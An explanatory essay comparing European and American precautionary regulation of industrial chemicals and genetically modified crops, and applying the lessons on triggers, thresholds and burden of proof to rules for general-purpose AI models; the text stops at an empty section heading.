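# What European and American rules for chemicals and genetically modified crops show about precautionary regulation of general-purpose AI

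## Two approaches to regulating an uncertain hazard

Precautionary regulation is the practice of restricting a product before there is complete evidence that it does harm. Governments have used it for medicines, pesticides, food additives, industrial chemicals and genetically modified crops, and the argument over it has run for about fifty years, much of it between the European Union and the United States. In the usual telling, European authorities ask a company to show that a product is safe before selling it, while American authorities allow the sale and step in once somebody shows that the product is dangerous. Legislators now face the same choice with general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents, whose builders cannot list in advance everything they will be able to do. Chemicals and crops have a record that AI lacks, because the two jurisdictions regulated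 the same products differently for decades and researchers have had time to study the results.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. The wording is modest because it limits both the threats and the measures it covers, and it does not require anyone to prove that anything is safe. In the same year, the Maastricht Treaty made precaution a basis of the EU's environmental policy, without defining it.

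People have since read much more into the precautionary principle, and by 1999 one scholar had catalogued 19 interpretations of it. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, reduced them to three. The mildest holds that uncertainty does not forbid action, so a regulator may act on incomplete evidence and a company cannot defeat a rule just by pointing to gaps in the science. The Rio Declaration takes this position. A more aggressive version holds that uncertainty justifies action. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, the text usually cited for this version, calls for measures against a threatened harm "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established". The most demanding version requires the seller to prove that a product is safe before it can be sold.

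Wiener and Rogers found fault with all three versions of the precautionary principle. The mild version is true but gives a regulator little guidance, since science is never fully certain and somebody still has to decide what to do. The claim that uncertainty justifies action does not help a regulator choose a preventive measure when nobody knows what is causing the harm. Making the seller prove safety is useful because the seller can often produce the information at the lowest cost, but too high a standard of proof leads to over-regulation. Taken literally, the requirement is also self-defeating, because a new regulation is itself a human activity with uncertain effects, and its supporters would have to prove it safe before adopting it. That argument is partly a debater's trick, but a rule that removes one danger can create another.

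Official EU doctrine is closer to the mild version of the precautionary principle than its reputation suggests. The main text is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), written partly to keep the principle from becoming a cover for protectionism. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a possible harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it as far as the data allow but still cannot determine how large the risk is. Any resulting measure must be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures, based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and open to revision as the science improves. Under the Communication, deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political judgment, and doing nothing can be the right response.

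EU law already places the burden of proof on companies for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which they may not sell until they have done the work to show safety. The Commission declined to make this a general rule and left the burden of proof to be decided case by case, a position repeated in EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary. Wiener and Rogers noticed how much the Commission's document resembles Executive Order 12866, President Clinton's 1993 instructions to American agencies on how to write rules. The two sides were not far apart, at least on paper. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that critics still complain that the principle paralyses decisions and stifles new technology, while defenders answer that it steers innovation without blocking it.

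### Hazard, risk and two ways of being wrong

Much of the transatlantic dispute is about the difference between hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is the harm a thing can do. Risk also depends on how likely people or nature are to be exposed to it.

NMP, a solvent in paint strippers, can harm an unborn child. This hazard is the same whether the solvent is in a sealed drum or on a worker's bare hands, but the risk is close to zero in the drum and considerable on the hands. In January 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on NMP in paint strippers. Uyesato and Bergkamp's *Reformed TSCA and REACH* describes how the proposal would limit commercial users' exposure through worker protection programmes, suitable gloves and a cap of 35% NMP by weight. This is risk-based regulation, which restricts a product in proportion to the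 likelihood and size of its harm in actual use. A regulator working from hazard alone would list NMP among substances that damage reproduction and press companies to replace it, whether or not workers wore gloves.

In the Commission's scheme, assessors identify the hazard, work out how the harm grows with the dose, estimate exposure, and combine the results into an estimate of risk. Evidence may be lacking at any step. The Commission says a cautious assessor may then assume the worst, but it admits that several worst-case assumptions together will exaggerate the real risk.

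Any regulator who decides under uncertainty can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which restricts something safe, and a missed harm, which allows something dangerous. Wiener and Rogers compare the choice to a criminal court's. Treating a product as innocent until proven guilty invites missed harms, while treating it as guilty until proven innocent invites false alarms. Without perfect knowledge, no rule avoids both. Page, writing in 1978, thought the choice was easy because missed harms damage health and cause deaths, while a false alarm costs only money. But false alarms can damage health too. A regulator who keeps a good medicine off the market harms patients, even though they will never know it. Economists have built formal models of how to weigh the two errors and when it is better to wait for more evidence.

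### The four regimes

REACH (Regulation 1907/2006, on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the EU's main chemicals law. Under Article 1, its provisions are "underpinned by the precautionary principle", and manufacturers, importers and industrial users are responsible for the safety of what they handle (European Union, 2025). Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties, and from ten tonnes must add a chemical safety report (ECHA, *Guidance in a Nutshell*, 2017). ECHA checks that the file is complete and issues a registration number. Chemicals that cause concern face stricter controls. Companies need authorisation to use certain substances of very high concern, such as carcinogens and persistent toxins,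 and the European Commission can restrict any substance outright. According to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026), the Commission had adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 as of July 2026. It dropped its plans for a full revision of the law in April 2026 (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026).

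In the United States the equivalent law is the Toxic Substances Control Act, or TSCA, which Congress passed in 1976 and rewrote in 2016. The EPA enforces it by judging whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk". Under the old law, a company notified the agency of a new chemical and could start selling it after 90 days if the agency had not acted. Since 2016 the EPA has had to make a finding first. It can find that the chemical is not likely to pose an unreasonable risk, that it does pose one, or that there is too little information to tell, in which case the company may go ahead only under a protective order. The agency must also review chemicals already on the market, starting with those most likely to do harm. The inventory lists about 85,000, many of which are no longer made. The EPA may no longer consider costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, only when choosing what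 to do about it.

A new chemical in the US now needs a government finding before it can reach the market, while under REACH most chemicals reach the market once the company has filed a complete set of data, without any official having judged them safe. *Industrial chemical regulation in the European Union and the United States* (Botos, Graham and Illés, 2019) still rates REACH as the more precautionary design, because Congress did not copy its central requirement that industry produce the data, assess the risk and manage it. The paper adds that American injury law punishes companies more harshly once a chemical has hurt someone, so some of the American pressure on companies comes through the courts after the sale.

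The EU requires a company to obtain consent before it plants a genetically modified crop in the open or puts it on the market. Directive 2001/18, which invokes the precautionary principle in its first article, also requires the company to submit an assessment of the environmental risks with its application. For modified food and animal feed, Regulation 1829/2003 requires a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, after which the Commission and the member states decide. Of the four regimes, this system of pre-market approval comes nearest to making the seller prove safety.

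The United States decided not to write a new law for the same crops. In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, reasoning that existing statutes could cover genetically engineered products as they did others. Under the framework, the Department of Agriculture assesses whether a plant could become a pest to other plants, the EPA regulates any pesticide the plant makes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks at food safety, mostly through voluntary consultations with companies. Maize that makes its own insecticide concerns all three agencies, while a soybean that survives weedkiller concerns Agriculture and the FDA, with the EPA regulating the weedkiller.

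### How far apart Europe and America really are

These four regimes seem to show that Europeans are cautious people and Americans are not. Journalists often drew that conclusion around the turn of the century. Wiener (2014) collects several examples, including a 2003 line from the New York Times, "Precaution is for Europeans". European politicians also liked this view, and Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, offered his own version in 1999.

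Wiener, Rogers, Hammitt and Sand set out to test the idea in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book of case studies centred on a statistical comparison. The comparison first appeared in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005). Earlier writers had mostly generalised from a few famous disputes, such as those over modified food or hormones in beef. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues wanted something closer to a random sample of everything people worry about. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, mostly academic work on how people perceive danger, with 11,992 entries in total. After dropping entries from other regions and merging duplicates, they had 2,878 distinct risks, from which they drew 100 at random. The sample includes snowboarding and roller coasters as well as formaldehyde and air pollution.

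For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, the researchers asked which side had the stricter rules. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the US was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. This method rewards early action as well as strict rules, since a government that acts ten years before the other gets ten years of points. Two researchers scored every risk independently and then resolved their differences. They also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 3 and used those ratings to produce a second, weighted set of scores.

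Across all 100 risks and 35 years, the average difference in strictness between the US and Europe was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, on a scale from −1 to +1, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. In *The Reality of Precaution*, a summary of the book of the same title, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) report that the US was stricter on 36 risks and Europe on 31, while the two were level on 21 and 12 could not be scored. Hammitt and colleagues found a small shift towards stricter regulation in Europe after about 1990, roughly as large as if Europe had overtaken the US on three to six risks in every hundred.

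The US was stricter than Europe in some important cases. American agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer, from aerosol cans in 1978, seven years before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. According to Fabry and Garbasso, American use of the two main CFCs fell by about 45% between 1974 and 1985, while European use rose by 10%. During the mad cow epidemic, the FDA turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had shown that blood could transmit the human form of the disease between people. The agency called this a "precautionary measure". Wiener and Rogers also list new drug approval, lead in petrol, fine particles in the air, cigarette smoking and nuclear energy as areas where the US was stricter.

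Political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American rules were stricter than European ones from 1960 to about 1990, after which European rules became stricter. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that only five of the 100 risks they sampled had followed that path, and that Vogel had generalised from prominent cases. Both sides attribute most of their disagreement to how they chose their cases.

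The random sample is much better evidence on the narrow question of whether European governments are more cautious across the board. But Hammitt and colleagues admit that it counts every risk equally, so the average would not show it if Europe were stricter on the great risks and America on the trivial ones. The scores also cover written rules, not enforcement, and record which side was stricter but not by how much. Where information was missing, the researchers usually scored a tie, which pulls the results towards "no difference".

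The case studies found Europe stricter than America after 1990 on both chemicals and modified crops. The sample also shows Europe stricter on genetic engineering (+0.29), but its results on chemicals are mixed. Europe was stricter on workplace formaldehyde (+0.37), while America was stricter on the risks of living near polyvinyl chloride (−0.30) and on workplace carcinogens (−0.19). Across the eight toxic substances together, Europe was slightly stricter, but the difference could be due to chance. The scoring also stops in 2004, before REACH existed and long before Congress rewrote TSCA. Differences between the regimes are therefore better explained by the design of particular laws than by national temperament. This makes it easier for others to learn from them, because a legislature can copy a law's design.

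### Rules for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many different products. The term comes from the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which has placed duties on the providers of such models since August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk. In the United States, states have acted before Congress, which has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The state laws mostly ask developers to publish safety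 plans and report incidents, while Schiff's bill would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.

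## What brings a product under the rules

Every regulatory law has a trigger, the feature that brings a product under it. The law's duties do not apply to a product without that feature, however dangerous it is. Legislators can choose a property of the product, such as toxicity, or something easier to observe, such as how a company makes it or how much it sells. Properties are more directly related to harm, but somebody usually has to test the product to find them. The production method is known from the start, but it is only an indirect sign of harm, and it can become less reliable as technology changes.

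### How Europe and America decide which crops to regulate

In European law, whether a crop falls under the GMO rules depends first on how it was bred. Directive 2001/18 defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. This definition covers plants produced by mutagenesis, the decades-old practice of treating seeds with chemicals or radiation and keeping the useful mutants, so legislators exempted mutagenesis by name.

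In principle, American policy starts from the product. Under the 1986 Coordinated Framework, agencies were to judge a plant by its characteristics and intended use, however it was made. But the Department of Agriculture had to rely on older statutes on plant pests and weeds. Under a 1987 rule, its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) treated an engineered plant as a possible pest if the developer had used a pest to make it. This covered most engineered plants at the time, because the main technique relied on plant-pest material, according to the *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Developers usually used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants and can carry new genes into their cells.

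In practice, the American trigger also depended on method, so developers could avoid it by changing methods. The lawn-care company Scotts used a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated particles into plant cells, to make a Kentucky bluegrass that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. None of the DNA came from a plant pest, and in 2011 the department concluded that its rule did not cover the grass.

### One trait, three methods

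Imidazolinones are weedkillers that block ALS, an enzyme plants need to grow. Changing a single letter of the plant's ALS gene can stop the weedkiller from working, and a breeder can get a tolerant plant in several ways.

One way to make a crop tolerate a weedkiller is chemical mutagenesis, in which the breeder soaks seeds in a mutagen, sprays the seedlings with the weedkiller and keeps the survivors. The chemicals company BASF sells crops with this kind of tolerance under the name Clearfield, including oilseed rape and sunflowers in Europe. Neither EU law on GMOs nor the American rules on engineered plants apply to them.

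A breeder can change one letter of a plant's DNA by gene editing, using a tool such as CRISPR that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the EU the edited plant is a GMO and needs approval before anyone can grow or sell it. In the US it currently falls outside the Department of Agriculture's rules if no plant pest supplied any DNA or was used to carry DNA into the plant.

The breeder can also insert a tolerant ALS gene from an unrelated species, which makes the plant a GMO in the EU. In the United States, a developer who inserts the gene with *Agrobacterium* must get the department's authorisation for field trials and later petition to be released from the rules. A developer who uses a gene gun and DNA with no plant-pest sequences may not have to do either.

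All these plants tolerate the same weedkiller, and spraying it too often will produce the same resistant weeds whichever of them farmers grow. Canada comes closer to choosing which plants to regulate by their properties, because its regulators ask whether a plant's trait is new to the species and could affect safety. They have assessed Clearfield crops as well as engineered ones.

### The EU moves part of the way from method to product

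Gene editing did not exist in its present form when the EU adopted its directive in 2001, so it was unclear whether the exemption for mutagenesis covered it. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and several other groups challenged France's use of the exemption, and the case went to the EU's Court of Justice (C-528/16). On 25 July 2018 the Court ruled that all plants from mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record. Methods that had appeared or mostly been developed since 2001 fell under the full rules. The judges reasoned that the risks of the new techniques might be similar to those of inserting foreign genes.

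The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson had a gene-edited cabbage at the time. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature* (quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018), and he wondered whether he had to dig it up. The Court of Justice of the European Union refined the rule in a second French case in 2023. According to its *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), random mutagenesis on plant cells in a laboratory dish stays outside the directive if breeders have long used the same method safely on whole plants.

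The 2018 ruling was also hard to enforce. No laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a natural mutant with the same DNA, so a customs officer inspecting grain can only rely on what the exporter declares. In *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave this as one reason for a new law. Parliament approved the text without amendments on 17 June 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). The new regulation, 2026/1388, entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, the European Commission notes. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

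The regulation covers plants made with two kinds of new genomic techniques (NGT): targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which adds genetic material from the breeders' gene pool. That pool consists of the species itself and any plants that breeders can cross with it, using advanced methods if necessary. Plants with genes from outside the pool stay under the old law.

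Category 1 is for NGT plants that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced. To qualify, a plant must meet these conditions:

- In targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Deletions may be of any size.
- There may be no more than three such changes in each protein-coding sequence. Changes in introns (stretches that cells cut out before making the protein) and in regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
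- In cisgenesis, a developer may insert a continuous sequence from the breeders' gene pool, use one to replace part of the plant's own DNA, or invert or move a continuous sequence that the plant already has. The result must either occur already in the gene pool or leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted.
- The total may not exceed 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning per single set of chromosomes. Maize has two sets, so its limit is 40, while bread wheat has six and may have 120.
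- The developer must not have intended the changes to make the plant tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticidal substance.

Once an authority has verified that a plant meets the conditions for category 1, the GMO rules no longer apply to it. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), category 1 varieties must still be listed in a public database, their seed bags must be labelled, and they are banned from organic farming. Every other NGT plant falls into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment and authorisation, with some adjustments.

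The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes this as a move to regulating plants by their final genetic make-up "rather than on how they were made", which is only partly right. The edited version of the imidazolinone-tolerant plant has one changed DNA letter, far below every numerical limit, but goes into category 2 because of its trait. The Clearfield version stays outside GMO law, though it may have the same changed letter along with many random mutations that nobody counted. The legislators excluded herbicide tolerance because careless use can breed resistant weeds or increase spraying, and they acknowledged that this happens whatever the breeding technique. If so, the concern applies equally to the mutagenised plant. The Council of the European Union presents the list of excluded traits as a sustainability criterion, added to the equivalence criteria.

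The numerical limits measure how much DNA a developer has changed, not how much the plant has changed, and changing one letter can switch off a gene. In late 2023 the French food safety agency ANSES questioned the scientific basis for the limits in the Commission's draft. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that plants within the limits are equivalent to conventional ones in the type of genetic change and in potential risk.

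The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* sets early 2028 as the date for the act that will specify how developers prove category 1 status. The Commission may amend the numerical limits without a new law, but it must first publish a report showing that they no longer reflect what nature and conventional breeding can produce.

### America tried the same move and a court reversed it

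APHIS had known for years that its trigger was out of date. In 2017 it said that potentially harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation" if the developer had not used a pest to make them and they were not pests themselves. It also worried that developers were starting to engineer plants that were already weedy. Under a rule it proposed that year, APHIS would have assessed engineered plants for weediness as well as pest risk, and exempted those that traditional breeding could have produced. It withdrew the proposal within the year, after commenters objected that it would hinder innovation.

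The rule that APHIS finally adopted in May 2020, known as SECURE, kept the exemptions and dropped the weed provisions. APHIS would judge a plant by its new trait and how that trait worked, regardless of how the plant was made. Edited plants were exempt if conventional breeding could have produced the same change, such as a deletion or the substitution of a single DNA letter. This exemption did not exclude herbicide-tolerant plants, so the edited imidazolinone-tolerant plant could qualify. A plant was also exempt if it had the same combination of species, trait and mechanism as one APHIS had already cleared. By December 2024 APHIS had exempted at least 99 engineered plants, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024).

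Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 the federal court in northern California annulled the rule for two reasons. APHIS had said for years that its weed rules were inadequate for engineered plants, then left them unchanged without explaining why it had changed its mind. It had also justified the breeding exemption with a 1989 report that found the risks of conventionally bred plants manageable, and ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences report that called the underlying assumption "not scientifically justified".

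The court accepted the exemption for combinations already cleared, because there APHIS had acknowledged and answered the contrary evidence. It did not find that edited plants are dangerous or that APHIS could not exempt them. But to treat edited plants like conventional ones, APHIS would have to defend the assumption that conventional plants are a safe baseline.

The ruling brought back the earlier rules, under which an engineered organism is regulated if its donor, recipient or vector is a plant pest, or if the agency has reason to believe the organism itself is one. APHIS (2024) confirmed that exemptions and permits from before the ruling remained valid, so a plant cleared in November 2024 kept its status, although an identical plant could no longer get that status by the same route in January 2025. In June 2025 the agency amended the published regulations to match the court's order.

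In May 2026 the USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) reopened the question of whether the department should distinguish between engineered and conventional organisms at all. The department wrote that decades of reviews had not revealed materially different risks, and asked whether it could move engineered organisms into its general plant pest regulations.

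The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the department also planned a narrower change for 2026, an interim rule entitled "Regaining Lost Efficiencies for Products of Biotechnology". Under the restored rules, a developer needs a new petition for every "transformation event" (each separate insertion of DNA), even when the crop and the trait are the same. In slides, APHIS proposes extending one clearance to later events of the same kind and easing requirements for plants that the EPA already regulates. The old process was still running on 9 November 2026, when APHIS announced a petition for an engineered maize, which Bergeson (2026) describes in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*.

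### Chemicals: how much, and how new

The EU's test for chemicals is quantity. Under REACH, each manufacturer or importer must register a chemical once it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough measure of exposure, because people and rivers are more likely to come into contact with a chemical made in bulk. It is also easy to apply, since a company knows its tonnage without doing any toxicology.

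However, tonnage is a poor guide to hazard. A company can make 900 kilograms a year of a potent carcinogen without registering it, while a company that makes 1,000 tonnes of a mild substance must compile the most extensive registration file. Because tonnage is counted separately for each company, ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms, nine tonnes in all, and none would have to register. Polymers, the main ingredient of plastics, are exempt from registration at any tonnage.

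REACH fills part of this gap with triggers based on a chemical's properties. Chemicals already on the market had staggered registration deadlines, and known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxins had to meet the earliest one, in 2010, from one tonne upwards. Ordinary chemicals in the lowest tonnage bands had until 2018. The rules on authorisation and restriction have no minimum tonnage, so the EU can act against a very hazardous substance even if no company makes it in bulk.

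In the United States, TSCA required companies to notify the EPA only about new chemicals, meaning those missing from the agency's inventory, which began with everything already in commerce. That starting inventory is usually put at about 62,000 substances, counted when the EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, three years after Congress passed the law. These substances were allowed to stay on the market without any safety test. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of them.

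A chemical's age is a poor guide to its safety, and asbestos, formaldehyde and the solvent trichloroethylene were all in use before 1976. The date also gave old chemicals an advantage over new ones. A company with a new, safer solvent had to submit it for review, while the solvent it hoped to replace had never been reviewed. Europe made the same mistake before REACH, with a list of just over 100,000 "existing" substances on the market by September 1981. REACH ended the distinction by requiring companies to register old chemicals too, and since 2016 the EPA has had to review the old American ones.

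### Compute thresholds for AI

The main AI laws use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a trigger. Compute has something in common with both tonnage and breeding method. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under California's SB 53, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and the heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

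*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the case for this approach. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against chip purchases and cloud bills. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and warned against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The check has to happen at the data centre, though, because an inspector with only a copy of the finished model cannot tell how its developer trained it, like the customs officer with the grain.

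Evidence from 2025 suggests that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in October 2025 by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, attributed recent gains mainly to new training techniques and extra computation at run time, rather than to larger models. A clearer case is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimated that training R1's underlying model took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold.

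Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability without repeating the original training. DeepSeek did this with a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, which then scored 72.6% on the same competition with about a twentieth of R1's parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

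Gains from reasoning at run time are harder to capture with a threshold on training compute. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57% without further training, by making it keep reasoning when it would have stopped. The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer its users.

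Compute is still useful despite these results. Among models from the same period built with similar methods, larger training runs still tend to produce stronger systems, which is why companies keep paying for them. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and would then fall below California's line.

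The number of models above any fixed training-compute threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI counted more than 30 trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations by June 2025. The drafters of REACH did not face this problem, because a tonne of solvent does not become more potent each year. The American crop rule of 1987 is a closer parallel, since it worked while nearly every developer used the same technique and became less effective as techniques changed.

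The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. REACH is similar in that it ordinarily sorts substances by quantity, but officials can act on a hazardous substance at any tonnage.

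In California only the legislature can change the threshold. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot update them itself or extend the rules to a dangerous model below the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 partly because it left out smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous.

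The AI Act improves on TSCA in its treatment of older products. Companies that released general-purpose models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so models already on the market are not permanently exempt.

A capability threshold is a trigger by property. It is a level of tested ability, for example in cyberattack or in helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It applies equally to a large model, a distilled one and one that reasons for an hour before answering. SB 53 indirectly introduces such thresholds by requiring large developers to publish how they define and assess them, so the company chooses both the threshold and the test. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but when a model fails one, it may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards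 to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, because it could no longer rule that out.

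## Who must supply the evidence

REACH makes companies find out what their chemicals do and pay for the tests, while American law left most of this work to the EPA. Developers of genetically modified crops pay for the studies in both Europe and the United States, although European officials demand far more studies than American officials do. AI developers also test their own products.

### A REACH registration from start to finish

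A company that wants to import 50 tonnes of a solvent a year first establishes exactly what the substance is, then asks ECHA whether anyone has registered it. If so, ECHA puts the companies in touch, because REACH requires them to share data. The newcomer may not repeat an existing study on vertebrate animals and must instead pay a share of its cost. One company, the lead registrant, submits the studies for all of them, and each company files its own registration with its identity, uses and tonnage. A company can submit separate data if sharing would be disproportionately expensive or would reveal trade secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies.

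Registrations therefore far outnumber substances. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) lists 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances at the 2018 deadline for volumes of 1 to 100 tonnes. That June, the agency announced that companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances across all tonnages. Companies have registered about 360 new substances each year since 2021, according to *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group.

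These are the main tests that each tonnage band adds to the ones below it.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health tests added | Main environmental tests added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, a single oral dose | Water fleas (short-term), algae, biodegradation |
| 10 to 100 | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, 28-day dosing of rats, a screening test for reproduction | Fish (short-term), sewage microbes |
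| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day dosing, harm to the developing foetus | Water fleas and fish (long-term), soil organisms |
| Over 1,000 | Effects on exposed rats and their offspring, harm to the foetus in a second species | Soil and sediment organisms (long-term) |

Instead of running a test, a company may argue that it is unnecessary or use results from a similar chemical, a method called read-across. For the animal studies in the top two bands, it must first send ECHA a testing proposal so that outsiders can offer existing data before a laboratory kills more animals.

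At 50 tonnes the importer must also write a chemical safety report, which compares the dose people receive with a dose the importer considers safe. Suppose the solvent caused no ill effects in rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for 90 days. Under ECHA's guidance, the importer divides that dose by 4 for the difference in body size between rats and people, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, by 10 for differences among people, and by 2 because 90 days is shorter than a lifetime. These factors multiply to 200, so the "derived no-effect level" is 0.5 milligrams. If users take in 0.1 milligrams, the ratio of their dose to that level is 0.2, and any ratio below 1 counts as adequate control.

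A company that had run only the 28-day study would have to use a factor of 6 instead of 2. The no-effect level would then fall to about 0.17 milligrams, and the same exposure would give a ratio of 0.6. Under this method, a gap in the data lowers the exposure a company can defend.

### What ECHA finds when it looks

ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 13,978 dossiers received that year, including updates. Staff checked 31% of them by hand for completeness, and the agency issued 13,600 positive decisions and 151 negative ones. A dossier is complete if the company has supplied something acceptable under every heading. A separate compliance check examines whether the studies are good enough. ECHA carries out this check on a selection of dossiers, often years after the chemical has gone on sale.

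Most of the dossiers that ECHA selects fail the compliance check. In 2016 the agency asked for more data after 168 of 183 new checks (about 92%), according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2018 it did so in 211 of 286 cases (74%), according to the Food Packaging Forum, a non-profit foundation. For 2024, JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* reports 313 checks and 208 decisions demanding data. That is roughly two decisions for every three checks, but some decisions may follow from checks begun the year before. In all three years ECHA concentrated on dossiers where it suspected gaps or on substances that worried it, so these rates can't be generalized to all registrations.

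CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* reports that ECHA had checked 16,100 dossiers by the end of 2025, or 23.5% of those submitted. Non-compliance was especially common in 2025 among companies that had left a joint submission to file alone. ECHA checked 13 of their dossiers and found almost all of them non-compliant. About 70% of companies sent the data ECHA had requested, and the agency referred the remaining 30% of cases to national authorities for enforcement.

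Some importers do not register their substances. In a recent enforcement project, inspectors in 29 European countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The Council of the European Union described the project in a June 2026 note to ministers.

The "no data, no market" rule therefore gets companies to submit paperwork much more reliably than evidence. Still, REACH has given the authorities files on more than 20,000 substances and an obligation they can enforce when a file is poor. The EPA had neither for most chemicals on the American market.

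### What the EPA can ask for

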